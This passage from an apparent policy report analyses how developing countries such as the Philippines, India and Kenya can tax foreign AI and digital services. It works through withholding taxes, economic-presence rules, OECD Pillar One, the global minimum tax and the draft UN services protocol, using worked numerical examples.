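In 2025 the Delhi High Court reached a similar result in a case about Amazon Web Services, a cloud computing provider. Amazon's customers were not paying royalties, because they used a standard service and gained no rights in its software or control of its equipment. They were not paying technical fees either, because a service "makes available" technical knowledge only if the customer can later apply that knowledge without the supplier. An AI service that answers a retailer's customers does not meet this test, because the retailer continues to need the service.

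Some AI contracts might be taxable. A developer that licensed its model's weights to an Indian company, with the right to copy and modify them, could well be earning a royalty. A developer that taught the company's engineers to build their own system might be making knowledge available. But income from subscriptions or per-use fees will usually be business profit, which India cannot tax if the seller is a US company with no permanent establishment there.

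Domestic law can go much further when no treaty applies. In 2022 the Philippine Supreme Court held that fees paid to a satellite company in Bermuda were taxable, because the service was complete only when equipment in the Philippines received the calls. Kenya has gone further by changing its definition of "royalties", which since July 2026 has included fees for using card networks and other private payment systems, according to KPMG's *Taxation of the digitalized economy* (2026). Kenya could add AI subscriptions to this definition, but the Indian ruling shows why this might fail against a supplier protected by a treaty.

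*The Implications of Treaty Restrictions of Taxing Rights on Services* (2024) argues that these treaties also hurt local service companies by favouring delivery from abroad. It finds that developing countries' deficits in services trade widened as the restrictions spread. Digital trade was growing over the same years, so the treaties may explain only part of this. The UN model treaty now has articles that would allow more tax at source, but they take effect only when countries include them in their treaties.

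### The retailer's $10 million

Suppose the Philippines withholds 15 percent of the retailer's $10 million payment for AI, and no treaty prevents this. If the supplier bears the tax, it receives $8.5 million and the state gets $1.5 million.

But the contract may contain a gross-up clause, which guarantees the supplier a fixed amount after tax. To leave the supplier with $10 million, the retailer has to pay $10 million divided by 0.85, or about $11.76 million:

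| | Supplier bears the tax | Contract guarantees $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer pays | $10 million | $11.76 million |
| Supplier receives | $8.5 million | $10 million |
| State withholds | $1.5 million | $1.76 million |
| State loses in company tax | Nothing | $440,000 |
| Country gains | $1.5 million | Nothing |

The $440,000 arises because the retailer deducts the extra payment from its profit, which is taxed at 25 percent. After that deduction, the retailer is $1.32 million worse off and the state is better off by the same amount. Hebous and colleagues note that gross-up clauses can change who bears a withholding tax. AI companies have a strong reason to want these clauses. Without one, at Anthropic's adjusted margin of 15 percent, the tax would take a supplier's entire $1.5 million profit on this contract.

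The clause determines who pays the tax only until the contract ends. At renewal, a retailer with a good alternative can demand a lower price to make up for the tax. Small customers who accept standard terms have less chance to bargain. In the earlier example of a monopoly with a unit cost of 40, a 15 percent tax on revenue would raise the price from 70 to about 73.5, and buyers would bear roughly a third of the tax.

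### When the supplier can credit the tax

Withholding hurts the supplier less if its home country credits the tax. The United States generally lets a company subtract foreign income taxes from its US tax, but only up to the US tax on its foreign income of the same broad type. US tax on $1.5 million of profit, at 21 percent, is $315,000. Even if all of this profit counts as foreign income, the supplier can credit only $315,000 of the $1.5 million withheld based on this contract alone. The US Treasury gives up that amount and the supplier bears the other $1,185,000, unless it can credit the excess against US tax on other foreign income.

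The profit often won't count as foreign income, because US law generally treats income from a service as arising where the supplier performs it, which for AI may mean the United States. Rules the US Treasury proposed in January 2025 would locate cloud income according to the supplier's staff, equipment and intellectual property. A company that makes a loss has no US tax to offset, though it may be able to carry the credit forward. If a treaty barred the Philippine tax, the company generally can't credit it, because it could have avoided paying.

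A gross-up clause combined with a credit can leave the supplier better off than it would be without the withholding tax. It receives its full $10 million from the retailer, and the foreign tax credit can eliminate the $315,000 of US tax it would otherwise owe.

### What withholding does to trade

Withholding taxes also discourage multinationals from shifting profit abroad. Suppose a foreign-owned company in Manila pays the ordinary 25 percent tax on its profit, and its parent overcharges it by $1 million for AI tools. The overcharge cuts its Philippine company tax by $250,000, and a 15 percent withholding tax recovers $150,000 of that. Charges for AI within a group will probably be hard to check, since the tax authority may not know how much a subsidiary uses or what an unrelated customer would pay.

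A state can also refuse to let the subsidiary deduct the charge. Australia does this for some payments by very large groups to related companies in places with tax rates below 15 percent. Treaties restrict this method less because the state is taxing its own resident, but the state must still follow their non-discrimination rules. The method would work poorly if applied to the independent retailer, which would pay $2.5 million more tax while the supplier paid nothing.

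Liu and colleagues studied how withholding taxes affected services trade between pairs of countries from 2005 to 2021. Each additional percentage point of tax was associated with about 4 percent lower royalty payments and 1 percent lower payments for technical services. If that relationship held for an increase from zero to 15 percent, royalty payments would fall by about half and technical service payments by about 14 percent.

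However, there was no clear effect on each importing country's total payments, which suggests that multinationals move their billing to countries with lower rates. An AI company could do the same by selling to the Philippines through an affiliate in a country with a more favourable treaty, though many modern treaties contain rules against this.

The Tax Justice Network's *Disservicing the South* (2026) quotes the finding to defend withholding taxes against a business-funded forecast of large economic losses. The finding is weaker support than it looks, because the estimates for total payments are imprecise. For technical services, the margin of error runs from a fall of about 1.6 percent in total payments to a rise of about 2 percent for each percentage point of tax. The data are therefore also consistent with a fall of 1 percent, as large as the one between pairs of countries.

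Hebous and colleagues add that the data do not distinguish payments within a multinational from payments between unrelated companies. A fall in payments could therefore reflect fewer inflated charges, as the tax authority intends, or an unwanted loss of useful services. The data also end before ChatGPT's release, so we can't tell from them whether a shop in Manila would buy less AI if it had to pay 15 percent more.

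### Significant economic presence

A country can instead adopt a significant economic presence rule, which treats a foreign company as present, and therefore taxable, once its sales or users in the country pass a threshold, even if it has no office or staff there.

India added a "significant economic presence" rule to its tax law in 2018, and it took effect in April 2021. The rule covers a foreign company that receives more than ₹20 million a year from transactions with people in India or interacts with at least 300,000 users there. OpenAI easily meets this test through ChatGPT. But KPMG concludes that the rule has no practical effect on companies covered by a tax treaty, because the treaties still require a permanent establishment.

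Even without a treaty, the state has to decide how much profit to attribute to the supplier's presence, and the usual method may attribute none to an AI company with no staff or assets in the country. Quiñones and colleagues object that such methods overlook the market's contribution. They have a point, since a company earns nothing from a model without customers, but an auditor can't use this objection to determine whether Indian customers account for 2 percent or 20 percent of the profit on a sale.

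Kenya and Cameroon avoid the problem by assuming a profit margin. Both treat 10 percent of a company's local revenue as profit and tax it at 30 percent, which comes to 3 percent of revenue. Kenya's government first proposed a 20 percent margin in a 2024 bill, which the president withdrew after public protests. The version that became law later that year replaced a 1.5 percent digital services tax with what is in effect the same tax at twice the rate. Draft regulations from September 2025 specifically include AI tools.

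The table shows what each rule would collect on $10 million of sales by a US AI company with no permanent establishment:

| | Threshold | Tax | On $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | ₹20 million of payments or 300,000 users | Ordinary company tax on attributed profit | Nothing, because of the treaty |
| Kenya | None since 2025 | 30% of an assumed 10% profit | $300,000 |
| Nigeria | ₦25 million of turnover, or other links such as prices in naira | 6% of turnover | $600,000 |
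| Cameroon | 50 million CFA francs (about $90,000) or more than 1,000 users | 30% of an assumed 10% profit, or of actual profit | Up to $300,000 |

The Nigerian terms come from rules that predate the new tax act of January 2026, so they may have changed. Cameroon's rule has been in force only since the start of 2026, so it has not yet produced a full year of revenue.

The three African countries can apply these rules to US companies because, unlike India and the Philippines, they have no income tax treaty with the United States. Before treaty exemptions, Kenya's rule would raise $12 million a year in the Philippines, the same as a 3 percent digital services tax. The actual revenue would be much lower because the treaty would exempt the US companies that probably receive most of the payments.

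Taxing an assumed profit also turns an income tax into a tax on revenue, which a supplier owes even when it makes a loss. Cameroon lets companies choose to pay 30 percent of their actual net profit instead, which is fairer to those with low margins but leaves the state with the lower of the two amounts. A company with a 15 percent margin would choose to pay 3 percent of revenue, since the tax on its actual profit would equal 4.5 percent of revenue. A company that made a loss would choose the tax on actual profit and pay nothing. To check the reported profit, officials would have to decide how much of the cost of training a model to attribute to Cameroon.

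### Collecting from a company with no local assets

A valid tax bill is of little use if the company ignores it. US courts have traditionally refused to enforce other countries' tax claims, so Kenya could not simply sue in California. It has to collect the tax before the money leaves Kenya.

If a business customer fails to withhold the tax, the state can make the business pay it. For sales to consumers, Kenya's draft regulations would let the tax authority order banks and other third parties to deduct the tax when a foreign company does not comply. Cameroon requires foreign companies to register, according to BDO's *International*. Côte d'Ivoire, which introduced a similar tax in 2026, can name companies that don't pay and suspend access to their services. Suspension would put pressure on an AI company but also cut off the businesses that rely on its services.

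Colombia charges foreign digital companies less tax if they register voluntarily. Its rule applies to digital services with more than 300,000 users in the country and annual income there above about $275,000, unless a treaty protects the seller. Card issuers, payment gateways and agents that collect cash must withhold 10 percent. A company that files a Colombian tax return pays 3 percent of its gross income instead. On $10 million of AI subscriptions, registering would save a company $700,000, and the tax authority would get a return to compare with card payments.

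A bank can withhold tax only if it knows what the payment is for. When a customer pays through Apple's app store, the bank may see a payment to Apple without knowing whether the customer bought an AI subscription or a game. It also may not know which affiliate sold the service, which it needs to know to tell whether a tax treaty applies. The tax authority can publish a list of sellers so that banks know which payments to tax, but it would have to keep the list up to date and refund tax that banks withheld by mistake.

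Who bears the tax also depends on where the bank takes it from. If the bank sends the AI company $18 of a $20 subscription, the company bears the $2 unless it raises its price. If card-network rules oblige the bank to send the full $20, it must charge the customer $22. The customer then bears the whole tax, even though it is legally a tax on the foreign company's income.

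## What would OECD Pillar One have given poorer states?

Kenya and Cameroon can apply their significant economic presence rules to US companies only because no tax treaty prevents it. OECD Pillar One would have overridden such treaties. It was half of a plan, alongside a global minimum tax, that more than 135 countries and territories joined in October 2021 through the Inclusive Framework, a negotiating forum run by the OECD and the G20. Pillar One's main proposal, Amount A, would let countries tax a share of the largest companies' profits based on where their customers are, with no permanent establishment required. *The Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A of Pillar One*, an OECD draft treaty from October 2023, sets out the terms but has never opened for signature.

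### From worldwide profit to a Philippine tax bill

Suppose an AI group earns $20 billion before tax on worldwide revenue of $100 billion. Of that revenue, $20 million comes from the Philippines, made up of the retailer's $10 million and the consumers' $10 million. Amount A would work as follows:

| Step | Treaty rule | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Revenue above €20 billion | $100 billion, so the group qualifies |
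| Profitability | Profit above 10% of revenue | 20%, so the group qualifies |
| Excess profit | Profit minus 10% of revenue | $10 billion |
| Reallocated profit | 25% of excess profit | $2.5 billion |
| Local link | At least €1 million of local revenue, or €250,000 in the smallest economies | $20 million, so the Philippines qualifies |
| Philippine share | Local revenue divided by worldwide revenue | 0.02%, or $500,000 |
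| Offset for profit already taxed | Only if local profit is at least €50 million | None |
| Tax | The country's own rate | 25%, or $125,000 |

Under Amount A, the Philippines would collect about 0.6 percent of what its residents pay the group. A 3 percent digital services tax would raise $600,000 from the same sales. The group would need a profit margin of 58 percent to owe that much under Amount A, and a group with a margin of 10 percent or less would owe nothing under it.

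The result depends heavily on where revenue counts as arising. Revenue from AI services arises where the customer uses them, which the company can establish for the Manila bookkeeper from a billing address, a user profile or the country code of a phone number. Advertising revenue arises where the viewer is, so ads shown to Indian users on a free plan would bring India some Amount A even if the advertisers were in London.

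The rule for large customers would help the Philippines more than most digital services taxes do. If a parent company in Texas buys AI for its Manila call centre, the AI company would have to look first at where the staff use the service, provided the customer is one of its 200 largest and pays more than €20 million a year. For smaller customers, it could use the billing address in Texas. The Philippines would still get no share of what the Chicago bank spends.

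In the treaty's first three years, a group could choose instead to divide its revenue from such services among countries in proportion to GDP. The Philippines has about 0.4 percent of world GDP, so if the AI group chose this method, the country would be credited with $400 million of the group's revenue instead of $20 million, and would collect $2.5 million.

The offset is meant to stop a country from taxing the same excess profit twice. An AI company with no Philippine office would have no local profit to offset. The treaty also counts withholding tax, which it converts into an equivalent amount of profit. But a 15 percent withholding tax on the $20 million would raise $3 million, which would count as at most $12 million of profit, well below the threshold.

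In India, the offset could matter much more. Suppose the same group sells $4 billion there and its Indian subsidiary earns $200 million. India's share of the reallocated profit would be $100 million before the offset. If the group has few staff and little equipment in India relative to its sales, the treaty treats 3 percent of those sales, or $120 million, as a normal profit. It then subtracts 90 percent of the subsidiary's remaining $80 million from India's share, leaving $28 million.

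### Who would pay

Most of the $125,000 would come from another government. Under the treaty, countries where the group earns unusually high returns must relieve it of double taxation. If the United States did so at its 21 percent rate, the group would save $105,000 in US tax and bear only $20,000 itself, so it would have little reason to charge the bookkeeper more.

A 3 percent digital services tax on the same sales would leave the country better off than Amount A only if the company bore more than about a fifth of the tax. Amazon's response to such taxes in Europe suggests that a company may bear less.

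Amount A would also be easier to collect than Kenya's tax. One company in the group would pay every country's share, and the OECD overview published with the treaty says that the tax authority in the headquarters country would typically handle the single return. But for each country that should provide relief and stayed outside the treaty, the Philippines would lose the corresponding part of its share. After the first two years, this would apply only to such countries that have an ordinary tax treaty with the Philippines.

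### Which AI companies would qualify

Anthropic is large enough for Pillar One to apply, but not profitable enough after its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. Its adjusted margin of 15 percent would not qualify it, because the treaty lets a group deduct share-based pay when it calculates its worldwide profit.

Anthropic couldn't be covered before its third year with a profit margin above 10 percent. A group that has not recently been covered must exceed that margin in the current year and in at least two of the previous four, and must average above 10 percent over the five years. Even then, Anthropic could deduct losses from up to ten years earlier, but not from more than three years before the treaty took effect.

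The deduction lets an AI company recover some of its training costs before it owes anything. But the treaty sets the normal return at 10 percent of revenue, however much capital the business needs. If investors had put $200 billion into the AI group with $100 billion in revenue and required a 10 percent annual return, its entire $20 billion profit would be a normal return, but Amount A would still reallocate $2.5 billion of it.

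Google's parent, Alphabet, easily passes both tests. The treaty uses the whole group's profit, so money that Filipinos spend on Gemini would count even if Gemini itself made a loss. At a group margin of 30 percent, $10 million of Philippine revenue would bring in $125,000 of tax, while the same amount spent on Claude would bring in nothing. If a group fails the tests, the treaty can still cover a division that reports its results separately and passes them on its own, which could matter for a profitable cloud business inside a less profitable company.

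Nvidia would have the most profit to reallocate. At the pace of its latest quarter, it earns about $260 billion a year on revenue of $460 billion, so Amount A would reallocate more than $50 billion. The true figure would differ somewhat because the treaty uses profit before tax and excludes gains on shares. The treaty treats revenue from a component as arising where the finished product reaches its final customer. A chip in a server delivered to a Virginia data centre would therefore probably count as a US sale, even if all the server's users were in Manila.

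For the first three years, Nvidia could allocate its revenue from components among countries in proportion to their GDP, as with services. The Philippines would then collect more than $50 million a year in tax, about as much as a 12 percent VAT would raise on all the foreign AI the country buys.

### What the revenue might have been

The treaty would have given countries the right to tax about $200 billion of profit a year, according to Alchempro's *OECD releases multilateral convention to tackle global tax issues* (2023). The OECD estimated that tax revenue worldwide would rise by $17 billion to $32 billion. The increase is much smaller than the reallocated profit because countries tax only part of that profit and some governments would give up tax that others gained.

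The OECD overview says that developing countries would gain the most relative to their current company tax revenue. The sums could still be small, because many of these countries collect little company tax. The IMF has estimated that Amount A would cover fewer than 100 groups and less than 2 percent of global profits.

If countries shared the $200 billion in proportion to GDP, the Philippines could tax roughly $800 million of it and India roughly $7 billion. At 25 percent, the tax would raise about $200 million a year for the Philippines and $1.75 billion for India, before offsets. These figures are probably too high, because large multinationals tend to sell less per dollar of GDP in poorer countries. They also cover every industry in the treaty, from phones to medicines, and most of the revenue would have nothing to do with AI. Even so, the Philippine total is less than a tenth of the $2.2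 billion that the state collects directly from outsourcing.

The estimates also predate much of the growth in AI profits. Nvidia's reallocated profit alone would now equal about a quarter of the old $200 billion total.

### What India, Brazil and Colombia objected to

In return for Amount A, countries would have to give up digital services taxes on all companies, including those too small for Amount A. The treaty lists nine existing taxes for removal, including India's two equalisation levies, which India has since ended. A country that kept or introduced such a tax would get no Amount A.

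India could have lost revenue by giving up its levies in exchange for Amount A. The levies raised about $470 million in their best year. If India's share of the covered groups' sales were only a quarter of its share of world GDP, Amount A would have brought in about $440 million before offsets.

India, Brazil and Colombia used footnotes to the treaty to object to parts of the offset, including the definition that triggers the 90 percent reduction and the way withholding taxes count. Brazil withholds tax on many payments for foreign services, so taxes it already collects would reduce its share of Amount A. Brazil and Colombia also objected to using the World Bank's income groups to decide which countries get gentler treatment. Both are upper-middle-income countries and would not qualify.

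India had two further objections of its own, to the timetable for companies already paying the taxes on the list and to a rule that no country could withdraw in the first five years. Under that rule, a government that had repealed its digital tax could not leave early if Amount A raised less than expected. Taylor Wessing's *OECD publishes Pillar One convention* reported in 2023 that the text was not open for signature because of these remaining differences.

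Countries with significant economic presence rules would also have to stop applying them to groups covered by Amount A, unless a tax treaty with the company's home country allowed them. On $20 million of sales by the invented AI group, Kenya's present tax would raise $600,000, while Amount A would raise $150,000 at Kenya's 30 percent rate. Kenya could still tax Anthropic under its own rule, because Amount A would not cover Anthropic.

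The treaty does not restrict VAT or generally applicable taxes that charge a fixed amount per unit or transaction. A country could probably keep a fixed charge per token if it applied to local and foreign AI companies alike, but it could not keep a 3 percent revenue tax aimed at foreign ones. This is odd because the fixed charge is the worse of the two for a country that buys AI.

### How the treaty stalled

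The treaty can't take effect without the United States. At least 30 countries must ratify it, and together they must hold 600 of 999 points, which reflect where the covered groups have their headquarters. The United States has 486 points and all other countries have 513. If the United States joined and later left, the remaining 513 points would be too few to meet the 550 needed to keep the treaty in force.

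In January 2025, President Trump declared that the OECD tax deal had no force in the United States. That September, an OECD official said talks on Pillar One would resume only after countries had settled their differences over the minimum tax, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OECD to Solve Minimum Tax Deal Before Pillar One, Official Says* (2025). By April 2026, another official said countries were more interested in continuing the talks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Countries More Interested in Digital Tax Talks, OECD Official Says* (2026).

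The stated goals of the talks are now much more modest than a treaty to divide profits. Bloomberg Tax's *G7 Expects OECD Progress Report on Digital Tax Talks by Year-End* (2026) reports that the G7 countries, including the United States, expected the talks to produce a "shared understanding" of the challenges by the end of 2026. In October 2026 the members of the Inclusive Framework asked the OECD for a plan for further work on taxing the digital economy, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*. Neither development gives a country such as the Philippines a basis for including revenue from Amount A in its budget.

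### The global minimum tax

The other half of the 2021 plan is in force in many countries. The OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026) describes it as a coordinated system of top-up taxes on large multinational groups. If a group with annual revenue of at least €750 million pays less than 15 percent on its profit in some country, another country can charge the difference. Usually the parent company's home country does this, but the low-tax country can collect the money first by adopting a domestic top-up tax.

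The minimum tax gives the Philippines nothing from the bookkeeper's subscription, because the AI company reports its profit elsewhere. It does affect the tax breaks that the Philippines gives to outsourcing companies. Suppose the Manila call centre, with $100 million of revenue, $10 million of profit and $40 million of wages, is in a tax holiday and belongs to a large Japanese group. The minimum tax exempts some profit based on local wages and equipment. In 2026, the wage exemption is 9.4 percent of payroll, or about $3.8 million. Leaving equipment aside, the top-up tax is 15 percent of the remaining $6.2 million, or about $900,000.

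If the Philippines does not collect that money, Japan can. The tax holiday then costs the Philippine treasury $900,000 that the call centre's owner does not get to keep. A domestic top-up tax would let the Philippines collect the money instead, without increasing the group's total tax bill. After the holiday, the 5 percent tax on gross income would be $1.5 million, or exactly 15 percent of profit. If the minimum tax rules count it as an income tax, no top-up would be due.

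In January 2026, the 147 members of the Inclusive Framework agreed a "side by side" arrangement for US-based groups, according to an OECD statement carried in a Shanghai university newsletter, SUFE's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2026). Other countries do not charge top-up tax on these groups' foreign profits, because the United States has its own minimum tax on those profits. International Tax Review's *Pillar One* page calls the arrangement a "controversial US carve-out deal". Countries can still apply a domestic top-up tax to profits that US groups earn on their territory.

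If a US group owned the Manila call centre, a Philippine tax holiday could therefore still save it money, depending on its US tax position. A domestic top-up tax would take back some of that saving, and the group might move the work to a country without one. The Philippines has to weigh that risk against the revenue from the tax, and AI gives the group another reason to leave.

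## What would the United Nations tax treaty change?

While the OECD talks have stalled, the United Nations has pursued two other ways around the permanent-establishment rule. A UN committee of experts has added articles on services to the UN Model, a template that governments can copy into their bilateral tax treaties. Governments are also negotiating a binding treaty, the UN Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation, with a protocol on cross-border services called Protocol I. The articles and the protocol would both let a country tax a foreign company's income from services even if the company had no office or staff there.

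### Articles 12A, 12B and 12AA

The UN Model now has three articles of this kind:

| Article | Year | Services covered | Limit on the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12A | 2017 | Managerial, technical and consultancy services | A percentage of the payment that the two countries negotiate |
| 12B | 2021 | Automated digital services, which need minimal human involvement | The same, but the UN suggests 3 or 4% |
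| 12AA | 2025 | Almost any other service | A percentage that the two countries negotiate |

Articles 12A, 12B and 12AA all base the right to tax on the payer's residence instead of the supplier's physical presence. The Philippines could tax the retailer's payment for AI because the retailer is Philippine, wherever the supplier's computers are. Article 12AA replaces 12A and covers "any payment in consideration for any service", except automated services, which 12B covers. An AI subscription would therefore normally fall under 12B, and a call centre's work under 12AA.

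These articles have had little effect so far. *Economic impact of Article 12AA* (2026), written by the consultancy Oxford Economics for the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), reports that only two treaties contain Article 12A and that neither is in force. Other clauses on technical fees, like the one in the India–US treaty, allow withholding in 23 percent of treaties between developing and rich countries and in 37 percent of treaties between developing countries. As with Article 12A, the Philippines can use the newer Articles 12B and 12AA only if the supplier's home country, which stands to lose revenue, agrees to put them in a treaty.

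### Article 12B and the two $10 million payments

At a tax rate of 3 or 4 percent, Article 12B would let the Philippines collect $300,000 to $400,000 on the retailer's payment. It could apply the same rate to the consumers' subscriptions, but would need card companies or other intermediaries to collect the tax.

The supplier can ask to pay tax on its net profit instead. The Philippines would then apply the supplier's overall profit margin to its Philippine sales, and tax 30 percent of the result at the ordinary company rate. On $10 million of sales, the tax would be as follows:

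| Supplier's profit margin | Profit on Philippine sales | Taxable share (30%) | Tax at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero or a loss | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 15% | $1.5 million | $450,000 | $112,500 |
| 30% | $3 million | $900,000 | $225,000 |
| 40% | $4 million | $1.2 million | $300,000 |

A supplier would choose the 3 percent tax only if its profit margin were above 40 percent. Few AI companies have margins that high, so most would pay less than 3 percent, and a company with a loss would pay nothing. Article 12B is still more favorable to the Philippines than Amount A, and it has no size threshold.

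### What Protocol I covers

Protocol I is meant to change the rules for many countries at once. *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) traces the negotiations to a 2022 resolution by the African Group, a bloc of 54 states led on this issue by Nigeria. Negotiators published the first full draft of the protocol on 20 July 2026 and debated it in New York in August.

According to EY's *UN releases draft Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation* (2026), the draft covers automated digital services, insurance premiums and a general category of fees for services. Its open-ended list of automated services includes online advertising, search engines and cloud computing, but not AI. However, a model that answers the Manila bookkeeper with no person involved fits the definition.

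The African Group still wants the protocol to name AI. According to Tax Justice Network's *Report of the Fifth Session of negotiations* (2026), the group asked in August to add AI-related services to the list and to change "minimal human involvement" to "no or minimal involvement" so that the definition clearly included autonomous AI. Russia also supported naming AI. The United Arab Emirates objected that the definition was already exceptionally broad and had no revenue threshold.

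Naming AI in the treaty would prevent some disputes but would probably add little revenue. If an AI service required too much human work to count as automated, it would fall into the general category, which the source country could also tax.

The rules on location would make more difference. ICTD, a research centre on tax in developing countries, explains that the draft goes beyond the payer's residence. For automated services, a country could also have a claim because the consumers or end users are there, or because the users' data comes from there. If the supplier's home country accepted the rules, the Philippines would have these rights:

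| Purchase | Under Article 12B | Under the draft protocol |
|---|---|---|
| The Manila bookkeeper subscribes | Can tax | Can tax |
| A parent in Texas buys AI for its Manila call centre | Cannot tax | Can tax if the staff count as end users |
| The Chicago bank replaces its Manila call centre with AI | Cannot tax | Cannot tax |

The Texas case is still uncertain because the draft does not define "end user" or "payer". Nigeria asked in August whether a parent company counts as the payer when it buys a service for its subsidiaries and they reimburse it, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Fifth Session of the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee* (2026). Norway proposed limiting the protocol to transactions between companies, since consumers would otherwise have to withhold tax. This limit would remove the tax on the bookkeeper's subscription and on the consumers' $10 million.

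Several countries could also claim the right to tax the same payment. If a German parent company bought an AI service for staff in Manila and Bogotá, Germany could claim that right as the payer's country, and the Philippines and Colombia as the users' countries. The draft appears to rank these claims, but Norway and Switzerland said the ranking might not stop several countries from taxing the payment at once.

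### Rate caps and the choice of net profit

The draft leaves the maximum rates blank. ICTD says it is unclear whether negotiators will fill them in later or let each pair of countries set its own. Setting rates bilaterally would bring back much of the bargaining that a multilateral treaty is supposed to avoid.

The caps would apply to digital services taxes and equalisation levies as well as income taxes, but not to VAT. If the cap were 2 percent, Kenya would have to reduce its 3 percent tax on companies from countries that joined the treaty. In exchange, those countries would have to credit the tax, which ICTD thinks would make suppliers less likely to pass it on to customers. A supplier that owed $315,000 of tax at home on the retailer's contract could subtract all of a 3 percent Philippine tax from that bill, so its home government would bear the cost.

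As under Article 12B, a supplier could choose to pay tax on net profit. The draft replaces the 30 percent formula with a "reasonable allocation" of profit that takes into account the country's share of the supplier's sales. If a supplier with a 15 percent margin had to allocate profit strictly by sales, it would owe $375,000 on $10 million in sales there, more than three times as much as under Article 12B. It would prefer a 3 percent tax on the payments, which would come to $300,000.

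But "reasonable" could also mean much less. Kenya warned that multinationals would use the word to argue that their profit belongs where they keep their intellectual property. ICTD identifies two further weaknesses. A company might place a few employees in the Philippines so that the country could tax only the profit attributable to them. A group could also leave little profit in the affiliate that sells to the Philippines, because the draft uses that affiliate's profit instead of the whole group's.

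### Existing treaties and the absence of the United States

Bilateral tax treaties cover 81 percent of the world's services imports by value, according to ICTD. If Protocol I applied only between countries without a treaty, it would have little effect on world trade. It could still matter to low-income countries, where treaties cover only 11 percent of services imports. But these countries are already free to tax most foreign suppliers under their own laws, and joining would limit that freedom.

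The July draft does not settle how the protocol would affect existing treaties. The draft Framework Convention would preserve rights under those treaties, but would require countries to move towards its principles and to renegotiate in good faith if a treaty partner asked.

For AI, the bigger problem is that the United States left the negotiations in February 2025 and says it will oppose the result. The protocol would apply only to companies based in countries that join, so the Philippines–US treaty would still protect a US company that sold AI directly to the Philippines. If the company sold through an Irish affiliate instead, the Philippines could tax the payments, provided Ireland joined and let the protocol override its treaties. The company could avoid that tax by selling from the United States.

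Protocol I could still matter for AI companies based outside the United States, including Chinese ones if China joined. PwC's *UN tax negotiations move from concepts to treaty text* (2026) adds that the UN work could influence national laws and future treaties even without US participation.

### What governments want

The African Group wants the protocol's core rules to apply between all countries that join. It considers withholding tax on gross payments necessary in practice, because poorer countries can't realistically enforce rules based on a foreign company's net profit. India also opposes opt-outs from the core rules, and objects to making its right to tax depend on another state's consent. It supports the option of paying tax on net profit but says the draft relies too heavily on each country's domestic law, which would make the option harder to use in some countries than in others.

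China wants flexibility to protect the balance it has negotiated in existing treaties. Many EU countries want each government to choose which of its treaties the protocol changes. France, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands are among those that also object to gross taxation. Their objection is reasonable for companies with low margins. Tax Justice Network's account of the August debate on the protocol mentions no statement by the Philippines.

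According to the same account, some European delegates stayed away from part of an afternoon session because the official leading the talks had dropped a draft they preferred. She told delegates that a majority could decide if they failed to reach consensus. But a majority can't make Germany or France ratify the protocol, and if only countries that import services joined, they would gain few new rights over suppliers in rich countries.

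The next session opened in Nairobi on 30 November 2026 and was due to end on 10 December. According to the Center for Economic and Social Rights' *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi*, negotiators had a revised draft of the Framework Convention, published on 16 November. Daily reports in Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025) show delegates still disagreeing on the fourth and fifth days about harmful tax practices, dispute resolution and exchange of information. At the end of the first week, Ireland repeated, on behalf of all 27 EU members, that protocols should be optional and that only countries that explicitly agree should have to change their existing commitments. By 7 December, the daily reports gave no sign of an agreement on Protocol I.

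Three more sessions are due in 2027 before the text goes to the UN General Assembly that September. Countries would then have to ratify it, so poorer states can't expect revenue from it before 2028.

### Dividing profit by formula

Some campaigners want to replace taxes on gross payments with a formula that divides a multinational's worldwide profit among countries. Each country would tax its share at its own rate. The formula could use sales alone or sales, staff and equipment together. Tax Justice Network's *Submission to Workstream II on Taxation of Income from Cross-Border Services* (2026) calls for more work on this approach.

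The AI group from the Amount A example earns $20 billion on revenue of $100 billion. It sells $20 million of AI in the Philippines and has no staff or equipment there. The tax would depend on the method:

| Method | Profit the Philippines can tax | Tax at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Amount A | $500,000 | $125,000 |
| Article 12B, net profit | $1.2 million | $300,000 |
| Formula using sales alone | $4 million | $1 million |
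| Formula giving equal weight to sales, staff and equipment | $1.3 million | $333,000 |

Under a formula, Philippine officials would also not have to work out how much of a model's training cost to attribute to Philippine customers, because the group would deduct the full cost before dividing its profit. However, the tax would fall on the normal return as well as rent, and would raise nothing while the group made a loss.

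A formula based on sales would be bad for countries that export services. Suppose an outsourcing group makes $100 million in profit, sells only to US clients, and has 80 percent of its staff and half its equipment in the Philippines. Under a sales-only formula, the Philippines could tax none of the profit. If sales, staff and equipment counted equally, it could tax about $43 million. That amount would shrink as AI replaced the Philippine staff.

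All the countries involved would need to use the same formula and have access to the group's worldwide accounts. Otherwise two countries could tax the same profit, or neither might tax it. Countries that would lose from a formula have little reason to agree to it.

### What exporters could lose

India has more to lose than to gain if every country can tax imported services. A 3 percent tax on foreign AI would raise about $60 million a year in India. But countries other than the United States buy about 47 percent of India's $204.7 billion of software services exports. If they all taxed those purchases at 3 percent, they would collect about $2.9 billion, nearly 50 times what India would raise from its own tax.

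Much of this would come from India's treasury. Suppose TCS earns $24 million on a $100 million contract with a German client and owes India about $6 million in tax. If Germany withholds 3 percent of the payment, TCS can credit that $3 million against its Indian tax, so India collects half as much. A Manila call centre in a tax holiday would owe no Philippine income tax to credit the withholding against. On a $100 million contract with a $10 million profit, it would lose $3 million unless the client agreed to pay more.

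India's actual exposure is probably much smaller, because many rich countries oppose taxing gross payments for services and might not use the new right. Under current law, the United States would not usually tax work that Indians do in India.

India could not use Protocol I to adopt Article 12B without 12AA, because the protocol covers both automated services and services performed by staff, and the July draft permits no reservations. Adopting 12B alone would let India tax automated AI services from abroad without giving other countries a new right to tax the work Indian staff do for customers there. But that advantage would shrink as Indian companies automate. If Infosys sold a German bank an AI agent that needed almost no staff, the service would also fall under Article 12B.

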